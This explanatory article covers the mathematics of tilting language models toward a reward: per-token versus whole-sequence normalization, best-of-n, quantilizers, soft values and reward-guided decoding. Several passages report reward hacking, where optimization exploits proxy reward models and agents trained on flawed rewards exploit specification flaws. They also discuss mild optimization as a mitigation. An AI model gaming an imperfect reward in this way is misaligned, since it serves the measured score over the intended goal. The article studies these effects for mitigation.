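# Tilting a language model per token, per step or over whole sequences, and how mild optimization compounds

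## What does it mean to tilt a language model toward a reward?

Tilting a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text, means making high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward ones less likely while keeping the model near its original behaviour. The reward is a chosen rule that gives each output a number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to turn a text predictor into a chat assistant, is based on this idea. So are many methods that leave the trained model unchanged and steer it only while it generates text.

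The base model is the model before any steering. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it has a probability for each possible first token; once it has drawn one, it has a probability for each possible second token, and so on to the end. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product, as Faria and Smith write it in *Sample, Don't Search* (2025):

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₘ | y₁…yₘ₋₁, x)

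From here on the prompt stays fixed, so p(y) will do.

The reward r(y) may measure whether a maths answer is correct, or it may come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers humans like. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a reward model is always a proxy for what people care about. Even the people supplying the data often disagree with each other. In two well-known projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. We therefore need to distinguish the proxy reward, which a computer can calculate, from the true reward, which nobody can write down.

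### The tilted distribution

Korbak and colleagues show that when the only objective is to maximize expected reward, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect. They concede that one best output may be enough for a translation or a summary, though a full distribution is still useful there, for example to show how uncertain the model is.

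The standard remedy is to charge for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/p(y))

The divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution π, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under π than under the original model. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. If a fair coin is altered to land heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. For a coin that always lands heads, the divergence from a fair coin is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for any coin.

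The objective is now expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the price of each nat:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖p), with y drawn from π

The distribution that maximizes it is the tilted distribution:

π*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p(y)exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add to one. The proof is short. Write out KL(π‖π*) using the formula for π*, multiply by β and rearrange, and the result is

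J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. Any shortfall in J is therefore exactly β times the divergence from π*. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) that this makes optimizing J the same problem as sampling accurately from π*.

To see what β does, suppose the base model has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2.

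| Setting | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0 |
| β = 4 | 0.634 | 0.291 | 0.075 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| β = 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 | 2.54 |
| Pure maximization | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

A larger β means a milder tilt. The early gains in reward require little KL divergence from the base model, but the last 0.09 adds almost half a nat. A tilt preserves the base model in the sense that two outputs with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other at every β. An output with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

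Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. On this reading, defining the wrong target is a separate mistake from sampling badly from the right one.

Sampling accurately from π* is hard because nobody can compute Z. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a response of 100 tokens, Z is a sum over roughly 10^470 texts. In practice, people approximate π*, either by training a new model toward it or by changing how they sample from the original model.

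### Best-of-n

The simplest approximation is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the base model, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

How far does this move the model? Rank all possible responses by reward and give each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a random draw from the base model has a uniform u. The largest of n such draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density under itself gives

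log n − (n − 1)/n

That is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 nats for n = 16. Because of the logarithm, n = 512 gives only 5.24 nats.

Several papers stated this formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is again a fair coin, with reward 1 for heads. Best-of-16 gives heads almost surely, which is about 0.69 nats from the fair coin, while the formula gives 1.84 and keeps growing with n. The formula overestimates because the same output can be drawn more than once. If no single response has probability above δ, the overestimate is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is under 0.0005 nats, so the formula is accurate for long, varied responses. It can be far too high for short answers, or for a model that nearly always gives the same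 reply.

Best-of-n resembles a tilt but isn't one. Faria and Smith show, under assumptions they call strong, that it behaves roughly like a tilt with β near σ/√(2 log n), where σ is the spread of rewards among the base model's responses. Using more computing power to raise n therefore moves the target further from the base model, whereas using it to run a sampler built for π* longer brings the sampler closer to a fixed target.

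A softer version fixes this by drawing n responses and picking one at random with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the distribution of the picked response converges to the tilted distribution, with a KL error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

### Why people stop short of the maximum

Preserving variety would be the only reason to limit optimization if the reward were perfect, but an imperfect reward adds a stronger one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring response among many is disproportionately likely to be one that the reward model overrated, and the problem gets worse as the number of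 responses grows.

Drawing more samples can greatly reduce accuracy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-n on a small Llama model with a reward model trained on human feedback. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

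Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why steering should limit distance from the base model. A reward model's accuracy is normally known only on the base model's own outputs, and a small average error there doesn't rule out large errors on outputs the base model rarely produces. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the base model's outputs, and let C measure how much more probability some better policy puts on its own outputs than the base model does. Then for any steering method, there are cases where it falls short of that better policy by at least ¼ · √C · ε. With ε = 0.1, this shortfall is 0.1 when C = 16 and 0.5 when C = 400, on a reward scale that may only run from 0 to 1.

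Tilting does not solve this by itself, because someone still has to choose how strongly to tilt. Khalaf and colleagues prove that as a tilt or best-of-n gets stronger, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is one best strength, and finding it requires measurements of the true reward.

Evidence from robots suggests that tuning the softness of selection helps somewhat. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The unsteered model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. With 75 candidates per choice, the better settings of soft selection raised that by about 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of that gain, and no single setting was best on both task success and safety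 violations under every kind of scoring error. The paper calls soft selection "a modest mitigation", which seems fair.

Other remedies change the score instead of the selection rule. Yu and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score for responses unlike the base model's typical ones, and accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 rose to 81.1%.

### Quantilizers and mild optimization

Concern about much more capable AI systems led to a similar idea, the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2015. A quantilizer takes a base distribution over actions, such as those a human might take, ranks the actions by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the best tenth. Setting q = 1 gives back the base distribution, and as q goes to zero, the quantilizer approaches picking the highest-scoring action the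 base distribution allows.

The attraction is a guarantee that holds for any hidden cost, even one nobody has thought of. A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times likelier than it was. So if c(a) ≥ 0 is the unknown cost of action a, then

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the factor as 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. If the base distribution leads to disaster once in a million choices, the 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. Among all rules that stay within the same factor, the quantilizer has the highest expected score.

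The same argument covers the other two methods. Best-of-n can return an output y only if y is among the n draws, which has probability at most n·p(y), so best-of-n multiplies expected cost by at most n. A tilt with rewards between 0 and R multiplies expected cost by at most exp(R/β). All of these bounds apply to a single choice.

The guarantee offers little protection if the base distribution is itself dangerous. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that it also requires an upper limit on how good the unmeasured part of an action can be. Without that limit, the base distribution might contain large hidden harms offset by equally large hidden benefits, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while discarding the benefits. In that case, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

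Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, training them to copy the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. Agents trained to maximize these rewards exploited the flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them each time. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat simple imitation on a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the only one where the theory gave any guarantee.

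These ideas are forms of mild optimization, which means choosing options that score better than usual without seeking the best possible score. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a system asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, rather than using enormous resources to raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Accepting any plan above a threshold isn't enough to make a system mild, because the most extreme plan also clears the threshold. A quantilizer avoids this problem by choosing at random from the top fraction of its options, so it can't single out the most extreme one.

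### Four units, two questions

So far the thing under selection has been a generic "output". In practice a tilt can act on four different units:

- A token: the method reweights the probabilities of the next word or word-piece and renormalizes before drawing it.
- A step: a line of reasoning, a block of text or one agent action, which the method treats as a single choice.
- A response: the method scores the complete answer and tilts once, with a single Z.
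- A trajectory: the full record of an agent's run, including what the environment sent back.

A trajectory differs from the rest because its probability depends partly on the environment. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the agent's action probabilities by the environment's transition probabilities. The agent's designer can tilt only the action probabilities.

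Tilting per token, per step or over whole sequences generally gives different distributions, even with the same reward and the same β, because a tilt that renormalizes at every token doesn't account for how good the possible continuations are. The choice of unit also raises the question of whether mild optimization at each choice stays mild overall. A long response or agent run contains hundreds or thousands of choices, and each one can bring its own factor of n or 1/q.

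## Is tilting every token the same as tilting the whole response?

Tilting every token is the same as tilting the whole response only in special cases. A token-level tilt renormalizes at every token, dividing by a total that depends on the text so far. These divisions change the odds between complete responses in ways unrelated to their rewards.

To see this, split the reward into one part per token, r(y) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ, where rₜ can depend on everything up to and including token t. If the reward arrives only at the end, every part except the last is zero. A token-level tilt draws each token from

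q(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) = p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) · exp(rₜ/β) / zₜ

Here zₜ is the sum of the numerator over every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole response:

q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / (z₁ · z₂ · … · zₘ)

The whole-sequence tilt π*(y) has exactly the same numerator, but it divides by the single constant Z. The ratio between the two is therefore

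q(y) / π*(y) = Z / (z₁ · z₂ · … · zₘ)

Z is the same for every response, but the product of the zₜ usually varies, because each zₜ after the first depends on the tokens already drawn. The two distributions agree only if the product is the same for every response the base model can produce.

Per-token tilting divides by zₜ, which is large when the likely next tokens score well. This division cancels the advantage that a prefix leading to good tokens should have had.

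### A two-token example

Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability. A good ending follows A half the time and B a tenth of the time. The weight exp(r/β) is 9 for a good ending and 1 for a bad one. The first token has no reward of its own.

A token-level tilt doesn't change the first choice, because there is nothing to reweight at that step. After A, the normalizing constant is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so the chance of a good ending becomes 4.5/5, or 90%. After B, the constant is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, so the chance becomes 0.9/1.8, or 50%. Averaging the two gives a 70% chance of a good ending overall.

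The whole-sequence tilt multiplies the probability of each complete response by its weight and divides the result by Z = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 3.4.

| Distribution | A, good | A, bad | B, good | B, bad | Starts with A | Good ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25% | 25% | 5% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Token-level tilt | 45% | 5% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Whole-sequence tilt | 66.2% | 7.4% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 73.5% | 79.4% |

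The whole-sequence tilt produces more good endings than the token-level tilt even when both move equally far from the base model. The original whole-sequence tilt moves 0.52 nats and the token-level tilt moves 0.44, but a milder whole-sequence tilt that also moves 0.44 nats still gives good endings 75.5% of the time, compared with 70% for the token-level tilt. A whole-sequence tilt needs only 0.34 nats to reach 70%. Some of the token-level tilt's divergence comes from changes that don't increase reward. In the base model, a good ending is five times as likely to come with A as with B. The whole-sequence tilt keeps those odds, as any true tilt must for outputs with equal reward, while the token-level tilt cuts them to 1.8 to 1.

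Changing β doesn't remove the problem. If B never led to a good ending, no token-level tilt, however strong, could produce good endings more than half the time, because half the responses would still start with B. A strong enough whole-sequence tilt could bring the rate arbitrarily close to 100%. The two methods also differ when the tilt is very mild. As the strength goes to zero, the gain in good endings is proportional to the variance in reward that is still undecided when the tilt acts. That variance is 0.17 for the token-level tilt and 0.21 for the whole-sequence tilt, so the token-level tilt gets about 81% of the whole-sequence tilt's gain.

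With longer responses, the token-level tilt can lose its effect entirely. For example, a maths solution might earn its reward on the last token, when the working has already determined what that token will be. Only one token can come next, so zₜ equals that token's weight and cancels it. The token-level tilt then returns the base model unchanged, whatever β is.

The same derivation holds with steps in place of tokens. Treating both tokens of the example as a single step would give the exact answer, because the constants inside a step merge into one. A response with many steps still has one constant per step, and each constant depends on the text before it.

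### Constraints and the three-bit example

Constrained decoding forces a model's output to follow a fixed format, such as JSON. It is an extreme tilt that gives valid outputs weight 1 and invalid ones weight 0. Most systems enforce the format one token at a time, by removing the tokens that would break it and renormalizing the probabilities of the rest. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that commercial services such as OpenAI's API use constrained decoding.

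Their example of the resulting bias is a model that writes three binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, under the rule that exactly one digit must be 1. The valid outputs are 001, 010 and 100. The base model gives them equal probability, so each should have probability 1/3 under the rule.

Token-by-token masking gives a different distribution. Both values are allowed for the first digit, so each has probability 1/2. After a 1, the other two digits must be 0, so 100 gets probability 1/2. After a 0, the second digit can still be either value, so 001 and 010 get 1/4 each.

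At every position, the mask in this example permits exactly the digits that can still lead to a valid output. That isn't enough to match tilting the whole response, because two valid outputs begin with 0 and only one begins with 1, and a yes-or-no mask doesn't encode those counts. Dang and colleagues make the same point about real formats, where what matters is how probable the valid completions are.

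The bias gets much worse for longer strings. With ten digits and the same rule, each valid string should have probability 10%. Masking gives 50% to the string that starts with 1 and about 0.2% to the string that ends with 1. The divergence KL(π*‖q) is 0.06 nats for three digits, 1.4 for ten and 30 for a hundred.

### Sharpening a model without a reward

The mismatch also appears without an external reward. Many chat systems have a temperature setting. Setting it to 1/α, with α greater than 1, raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalizes, which makes likely tokens likelier.

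The whole-sequence counterpart is the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete response to the power α and normalizes once:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

This is a whole-sequence tilt whose reward is log p(y), the log-probability of the response under the base model. Since p(y) · exp(log p(y)/β) = p(y)^(1+1/β), the power is α = 1 + 1/β. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so low-temperature sampling is the token-level tilt for the same reward and the same β.

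Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two are equivalent, and their Proposition 1 shows that they aren't. The proof compares the weight that each method gives to a candidate next token v. Every complete response that continues through v is one of its futures, and the two weights are:

- power distribution: Σ p(future)^α, a sum of powers
- low temperature: (Σ p(future))^α, a power of a sum

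They conclude that the power distribution favours tokens with few but likely futures, whereas low temperature favours tokens with many unlikely ones. The power distribution gives a token v its low-temperature weight multiplied by Σ p(future | v)^α. This factor is 1 if v has a single possible future and N^(1−α) if it has N equally likely futures. For α = 4 and ten equally likely futures, the factor is 1/1000.

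Karan and Du illustrate this with two-token strings. When the strings' probabilities are rescaled to add to one, ab has 44.4%, and ba and bb have 27.8% each. At α = 2, the power distribution raises ab to 56.1%. Low temperature lowers it to 39.0%, even though ab is the most likely string and low temperature is meant to favour likely text. This happens because b is the more likely first token, and low temperature sharpens the choice of first token before b's probability is split between ba and bb.

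In a later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove that for any α above 1, there is a model over two-token strings whose power and low-temperature distributions are nearly disjoint. Their construction produces a large gap even with moderate numbers. Suppose the first token is *a* with probability 25%, followed by one certain continuation, or *b* with probability 75%, followed by any of 20 equally likely continuations. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling picks *a* 1.2% of the time, while sampling from the power distribution picks it 99% of the time.

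Whether it helps to favor tokens with few but likely futures depends on the task. Karan and Du argue that it helps with reasoning, where one badly chosen token can leave only continuations that are each unlikely. But a token can also have many futures because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the power distribution penalizes that token too. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found that among responses to a single prompt, higher probability was not a reliable sign of correctness.

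Two papers give the exact relation between the distributions, using the product of constants derived above. Zenn and Geiping state that low temperature can match the power distribution only if the constants are identical across all reachable prefixes. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, require only that the product be the same for every sequence, which is the correct condition. Suppose a model picks A or B at even odds and then makes one more even choice, at the second token if it picked A and at the third if it picked B. The constants differ between the two prefixes, but their products are equal, so low temperature matches the power distribution.

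### How the gap grows with length

Each extra token brings another normalizing constant, so the two distributions can differ more on longer responses. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) prove how large this difference can get for pruning, which removes unlikely next tokens before drawing one. Top-k pruning keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-π pruning, better known as top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold π. Local pruning renormalizes at every token, as nearly all software does. Global pruning removes the same tokens but normalizes once, over complete texts.

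They prove that for some language models, the KL divergences between the local and global versions, KL(local‖global) and KL(global‖local), both grow at least in proportion to the maximum length T.

One of their constructions is a model that either writes a single token and stops, or writes a different token and then continues with random tokens up to the length limit. Suppose the two options are equally likely and pruning keeps half of the probability at each random token. Local pruning restores the lost half every time, so the long option stays at 50%. Under global pruning the losses accumulate, so the long option falls to about 0.1% after ten random tokens, and every further token adds about 0.35 nats to KL(local‖global).

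Gareev and colleagues also prove an upper limit of T · log(1/s) for a text of T tokens, where s is the smallest share of probability that pruning keeps at any position. For top-π with a threshold of 0.9, the limit is about 0.105 nats per token, or 54 nats for 512 tokens.

The lower bound is about worst cases, and a model built for a proof says little about ordinary ones. There is some reason to expect roughly linear growth anyway. For any token-level tilt, the gap has an exact formula, with averages over responses drawn from q:

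KL(q‖π*) = log(average of z₁ · … · zₘ) − average of log(z₁ · … · zₘ)

This gap is zero when the product never varies and grows as the product varies more. If the logarithms of the constants varied independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap would be about 0.005 nats per token, or 5 nats over a thousand tokens. Real constants aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. Gareev and colleagues computed the products for texts from Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and found that the products differed from text to text, though less when k was large.

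Global pruning produced worse text than local pruning in most of the same paper's settings, so the global version is not necessarily the better one to use. A single normalizing constant guarantees that relative probabilities follow the chosen weights, but those weights may be poor.

### When the units agree

The two tilts are the same if the tokens are independent and the reward is a sum of separate token scores. Then zₜ doesn't depend on the prefix, so the product of the zₜ is the same for every response.

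*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* works through this case for a reward that is the average of m token scores. Each token then contributes only 1/m of its score to the total, so

exp(r(y)/β) = exp(r(y₁)/(mβ)) · … · exp(r(yₘ)/(mβ))

A whole-sequence tilt with strength β is therefore identical to a token-level tilt with strength mβ. For a 100-token response, β = 0.01 on the whole response matches β = 1 on each token. If the reward is the sum of the scores instead of their average, the same β gives the same tilt at both levels. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which unit it applies to and how the reward scales with length.

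Both conditions are necessary in general, and each earlier example violates one of them. In the A/B example, the reward is a sum of token scores, but the ending depends on the first token. In the three-bit example, the digits are independent, but "exactly one 1" is a property of the whole string that can't be expressed as a sum of separate digit scores. The paper says that a language model's tokens will "absolutely not" be independent and that its reward will "almost certainly not" be additive. It also finds that the agreement is specific to exact tilts. Even when both conditions hold, best-of-n on each token differs from best-of-n on the whole block.

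### Label bias

The problem is older than large language models. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2019) reviews earlier work on it under the name label bias, citing a 1991 work by Léon Bottou. Label bias arose in models that read a sentence from left to right and gave each word a label, such as its grammatical category. At each word, the probabilities of the possible next labels had to add to one, so a label with only one plausible successor passed on nearly all of its probability, even when the next word showed that the label was wrong. The prefix 1 in the three-bit example benefits in the same way, since it passes its whole 50% to its only valid continuation.

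Later work proved that models of this kind, whose predictions depend only on the words read so far, can represent fewer distributions than models that normalize once over the whole sequence. Goyal and colleagues point out that this limitation disappears, in principle, when a sufficiently powerful model reads the entire input before producing any output. In that case, renormalizing at every token does not by itself limit which distributions the model can represent.

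The tilted distribution π*, like any distribution over responses, breaks down into next-token probabilities that add to one at each position. In the A/B example, π* picks A 73.5% of the time, then gives a good ending 90% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. The token-level tilt gives the same second-token probabilities but leaves the first choice at 50%. Weighting A by 5 and B by 1.8, the average weights of their endings, corrects this.

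## What score would make a token-by-token tilt exact?

A token-by-token tilt is exact if each candidate token's weight is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might finish the response from there. This average is the tilted value of the partial response, or prefix:

V(y₁…yₜ) = E[exp(r(y)/β) | y₁…yₜ], with the remaining tokens drawn from p

For an empty prefix, V is Z. For a complete response, it is exp(r(y)/β).

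To see why this works, add up π* over every response that begins with a given prefix. Each of them has base probability p(prefix) · p(rest | prefix), so the total is

π*(prefix) = p(prefix) · V(prefix) / Z

Dividing this by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter gives the next-token probability, and Z cancels:

π*(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) = p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) · V(y₁…yₜ) / V(y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so sampling each token in proportion to p × V reproduces the whole-sequence tilt exactly, as Rohatgi and colleagues prove. The normalizing constants still vary from prefix to prefix, but each equals the weight applied at the previous step, so they cancel over a whole response and leave only Z.

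In the A/B example, V(A) = 5 and V(B) = 1.8, so the chance of starting with A is 5/(5 + 1.8), or 73.5%, which matches the whole-sequence tilt. In the three-bit example, V is the probability that the base model completes the string validly, which is 1/4 after a 1 and 1/2 after a 0. The first digit is then 1 with the correct probability, 1/3.

### Average reward is a different score

Many methods score a prefix by the average reward of its completions and then put that average into exp(·/β). The score that would make the tilt exact is β log V, often called the soft value. If a good ending in the A/B example has reward 1 and a bad one has reward 0, a weight of 9 means β = 1/log 9, or about 0.455.

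| | Average reward | Soft value, β log V | Best possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Score of B | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Chance of starting with A | 70.7% | 73.5% | 50% |

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the soft value always lies between the average and the maximum. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β goes to zero.

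The average is the right score if steering stops after the next token and the base model writes the rest of the response. The soft value is the expected reward if steering continues, minus the penalty for further divergence from the base model. After A, continued steering gives a good ending 90% of the time and diverges by another 0.37 nats, so the soft value is 0.9 − 0.455 × 0.37 = 0.73.

The gap between 70.7% and 73.5% is small, but it can be much larger when good completions are rare. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree with two branches. The left branch always gives reward 0.1, while the right gives reward 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the left has the higher average reward, 0.1 against 0.05. If the base model picks each branch half the time and β is 0.1, tilting by average reward picks the right branch 38% of the time, while the exact tilt picks it 99.8%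 of the time. As β goes to zero, the reward approaches 0.1 when tilting by the average and 1 under the exact tilt.

The paper also concludes that average-reward scoring can diverge further from the base model in this tree. But its calculation counts only the divergence at the first choice, and the exact tilt diverges by another log 20, or about 3 nats, to reach the 5% outcome.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, 2025) object to average reward for a different reason. In their counterexample, one prefix leads equally often to rewards of 6 and −6, and another always leads to 4. Scoring by average reward ranks the second prefix higher (4 against 0), even though only the first can lead to the best response. They conclude that a prefix's score shouldn't depend on the base model, and they train a scorer to predict the reward of the best completion.

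Scoring a prefix by its best completion makes sense if the aim is to find the highest-scoring completion, but it doesn't reproduce a tilt, which depends on how likely the good completions are. In the A/B example, both prefixes can reach a good ending, so their best-completion scores are tied and the first choice stays at 50%. The soft value already handles the paper's counterexample, since it ranks the first prefix higher whenever β is below about 3.

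### What the exact value would save

Without V, the simplest exact method is to draw a complete response from the base model, accept it with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and start again if it fails. Rohatgi and colleagues compare this with token-by-token sampling using two coverage coefficients:

- The sequence-level coefficient is the largest value of π*(y)/p(y) over all complete responses.
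- The action-level coefficient is the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for a single next token, over all prefixes.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the compute needed for rejection sampling over complete responses grows with the sequence-level coefficient. Sampling with the exact V takes compute that grows with the action-level coefficient times the number of tokens.

Rejecting whole responses can take exponentially more sampling than redrawing individual tokens. Suppose a model writes 100 letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and the rule forbids c. A complete response passes with probability (2/3)^100, so drawing whole responses until one passes takes about 4 × 10^17 responses on average. Redrawing each letter until it isn't c takes about 150 letters in total.

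In the A/B example, the action-level coefficient exceeds the sequence-level one, which Rohatgi and colleagues state never happens. The sequence-level coefficient is 9/3.4, or about 2.6. The action-level coefficient is 5, because the tilt raises the chance of a good ending after B from 10% to 50%. Token-by-token sampling therefore doesn't always take less computation for short outputs.

### Why the value is hard to compute

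V, like Z, is hard to compute because the number of possible completions grows exponentially with length. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that every whole-sequence tilt corresponds to exactly one next-token model. Computing that model from the rewards takes exponential time in the length, while recovering the rewards from the model takes only linear time.

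A better sampling algorithm can't avoid this computation in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with a base model that writes uniformly random binary strings and a reward of 1 for a hidden random set of them. The set holds a fraction 10/C of the strings, and they choose β so that each string in it gets weight C. The tilted distribution then puts at least 90% of its probability on the set. But an algorithm that checks C/40 strings has at most a one in four chance of finding a member, and if it finds none, it can't distinguish this case from one where every string has reward 0. Any accurate method that can only draw samples and check rewards therefore needs a number of checks proportional to C, and C can be nearly as large as the number of strings.

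Estimating V from a few completions has the same problem. Suppose one completion in a thousand earns reward 1, the rest earn 0, and β is 0.1. Then V is about 23, and almost all of it comes from the rare success. If we sample 100 completions, there is a 90% chance that none of them succeeds and the estimate is 1.

### Scorers trained on sampled completions

In practice, people train a network to predict the value, which spreads the computation over many prompts. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies two ways to do this. The first, from FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021), samples complete responses from the base model, scores them, and trains the network to predict the final reward from every prefix. The second trains the network's score for each prefix to match the average of its own scores for the possible next tokens, weighted by their base probabilities.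 This method can learn from text that the base model didn't write.

Both versions use squared error, so they learn the average reward. Mudgal and colleagues prove that multiplying each token's base probability by the exponential of that score is optimal for an objective defined one token at a time. They call this objective "more restrictive" than the whole-sequence one.

Changing the training target fixes the mismatch in principle. If the network learns to predict exp(r/β) instead of r, Rohatgi and colleagues note, it converges to V given enough data and a network capable of representing it. With rewards of 0 and 1, even that change is unnecessary. If q is the probability that the base model succeeds from a prefix, then

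V = 1 + q · (exp(1/β) − 1)

In the A/B example this gives 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 and 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.8. A network that predicts average reward already predicts q, so the method's only mistake is how it uses the prediction. With graded rewards the average isn't enough, because two prefixes with the same average can have different tilted values.

### Reward models applied to fragments

Applying an existing reward model to unfinished text avoids the work of building a new scorer. ARGS, a 2024 method by Khanov and colleagues, does this for each candidate token. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that this is unsound. Reward models usually learn from pairs of complete responses, one preferred to the other. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two final scores, so it does not constrain the score of a fragment.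 A reward model could fit the data perfectly while giving every fragment a score of zero, and steering would then change only the last token.

This proves only that fragment scores can be arbitrary. A trained network may still give sensible scores to text it was never trained to judge, and ARGS improved on the unsteered model in all three of the paper's reward comparisons.

The proposed remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on the openings of responses. It cuts both responses in each preference pair to the same length and keeps the original label, so the opening of the preferred response counts as preferred. With unlimited data, the difference between two openings' scores then reflects how often responses with the first opening are preferred to responses with the second.

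PARGS doesn't sample from the whole-sequence tilt either, as the paper acknowledges. It proves that each next-token probability is proportional to a ratio of two policies:

π(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ∝ πₜ(y₁…yₜ) / πₜ₋₁(y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here πₜ is the base model's distribution over prefixes of length t, tilted by the fragment scores. A true next-token probability is a ratio whose numerator and denominator come from the same distribution over complete responses, but in PARGS they come from two different tilts. The two tilts agree if the fragment score is β log V, because each πₜ is then the distribution of the first t tokens under π*. Rashid and colleagues consider the mismatch a necessary trade-off because the exact sum is intractable.

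The experiments measured average reward on 100 samples per task, using a separate reward model. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering in a dialogue, and following varied instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. DPO and PPO fine-tune the language model itself.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding (FUDGE version) | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
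| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

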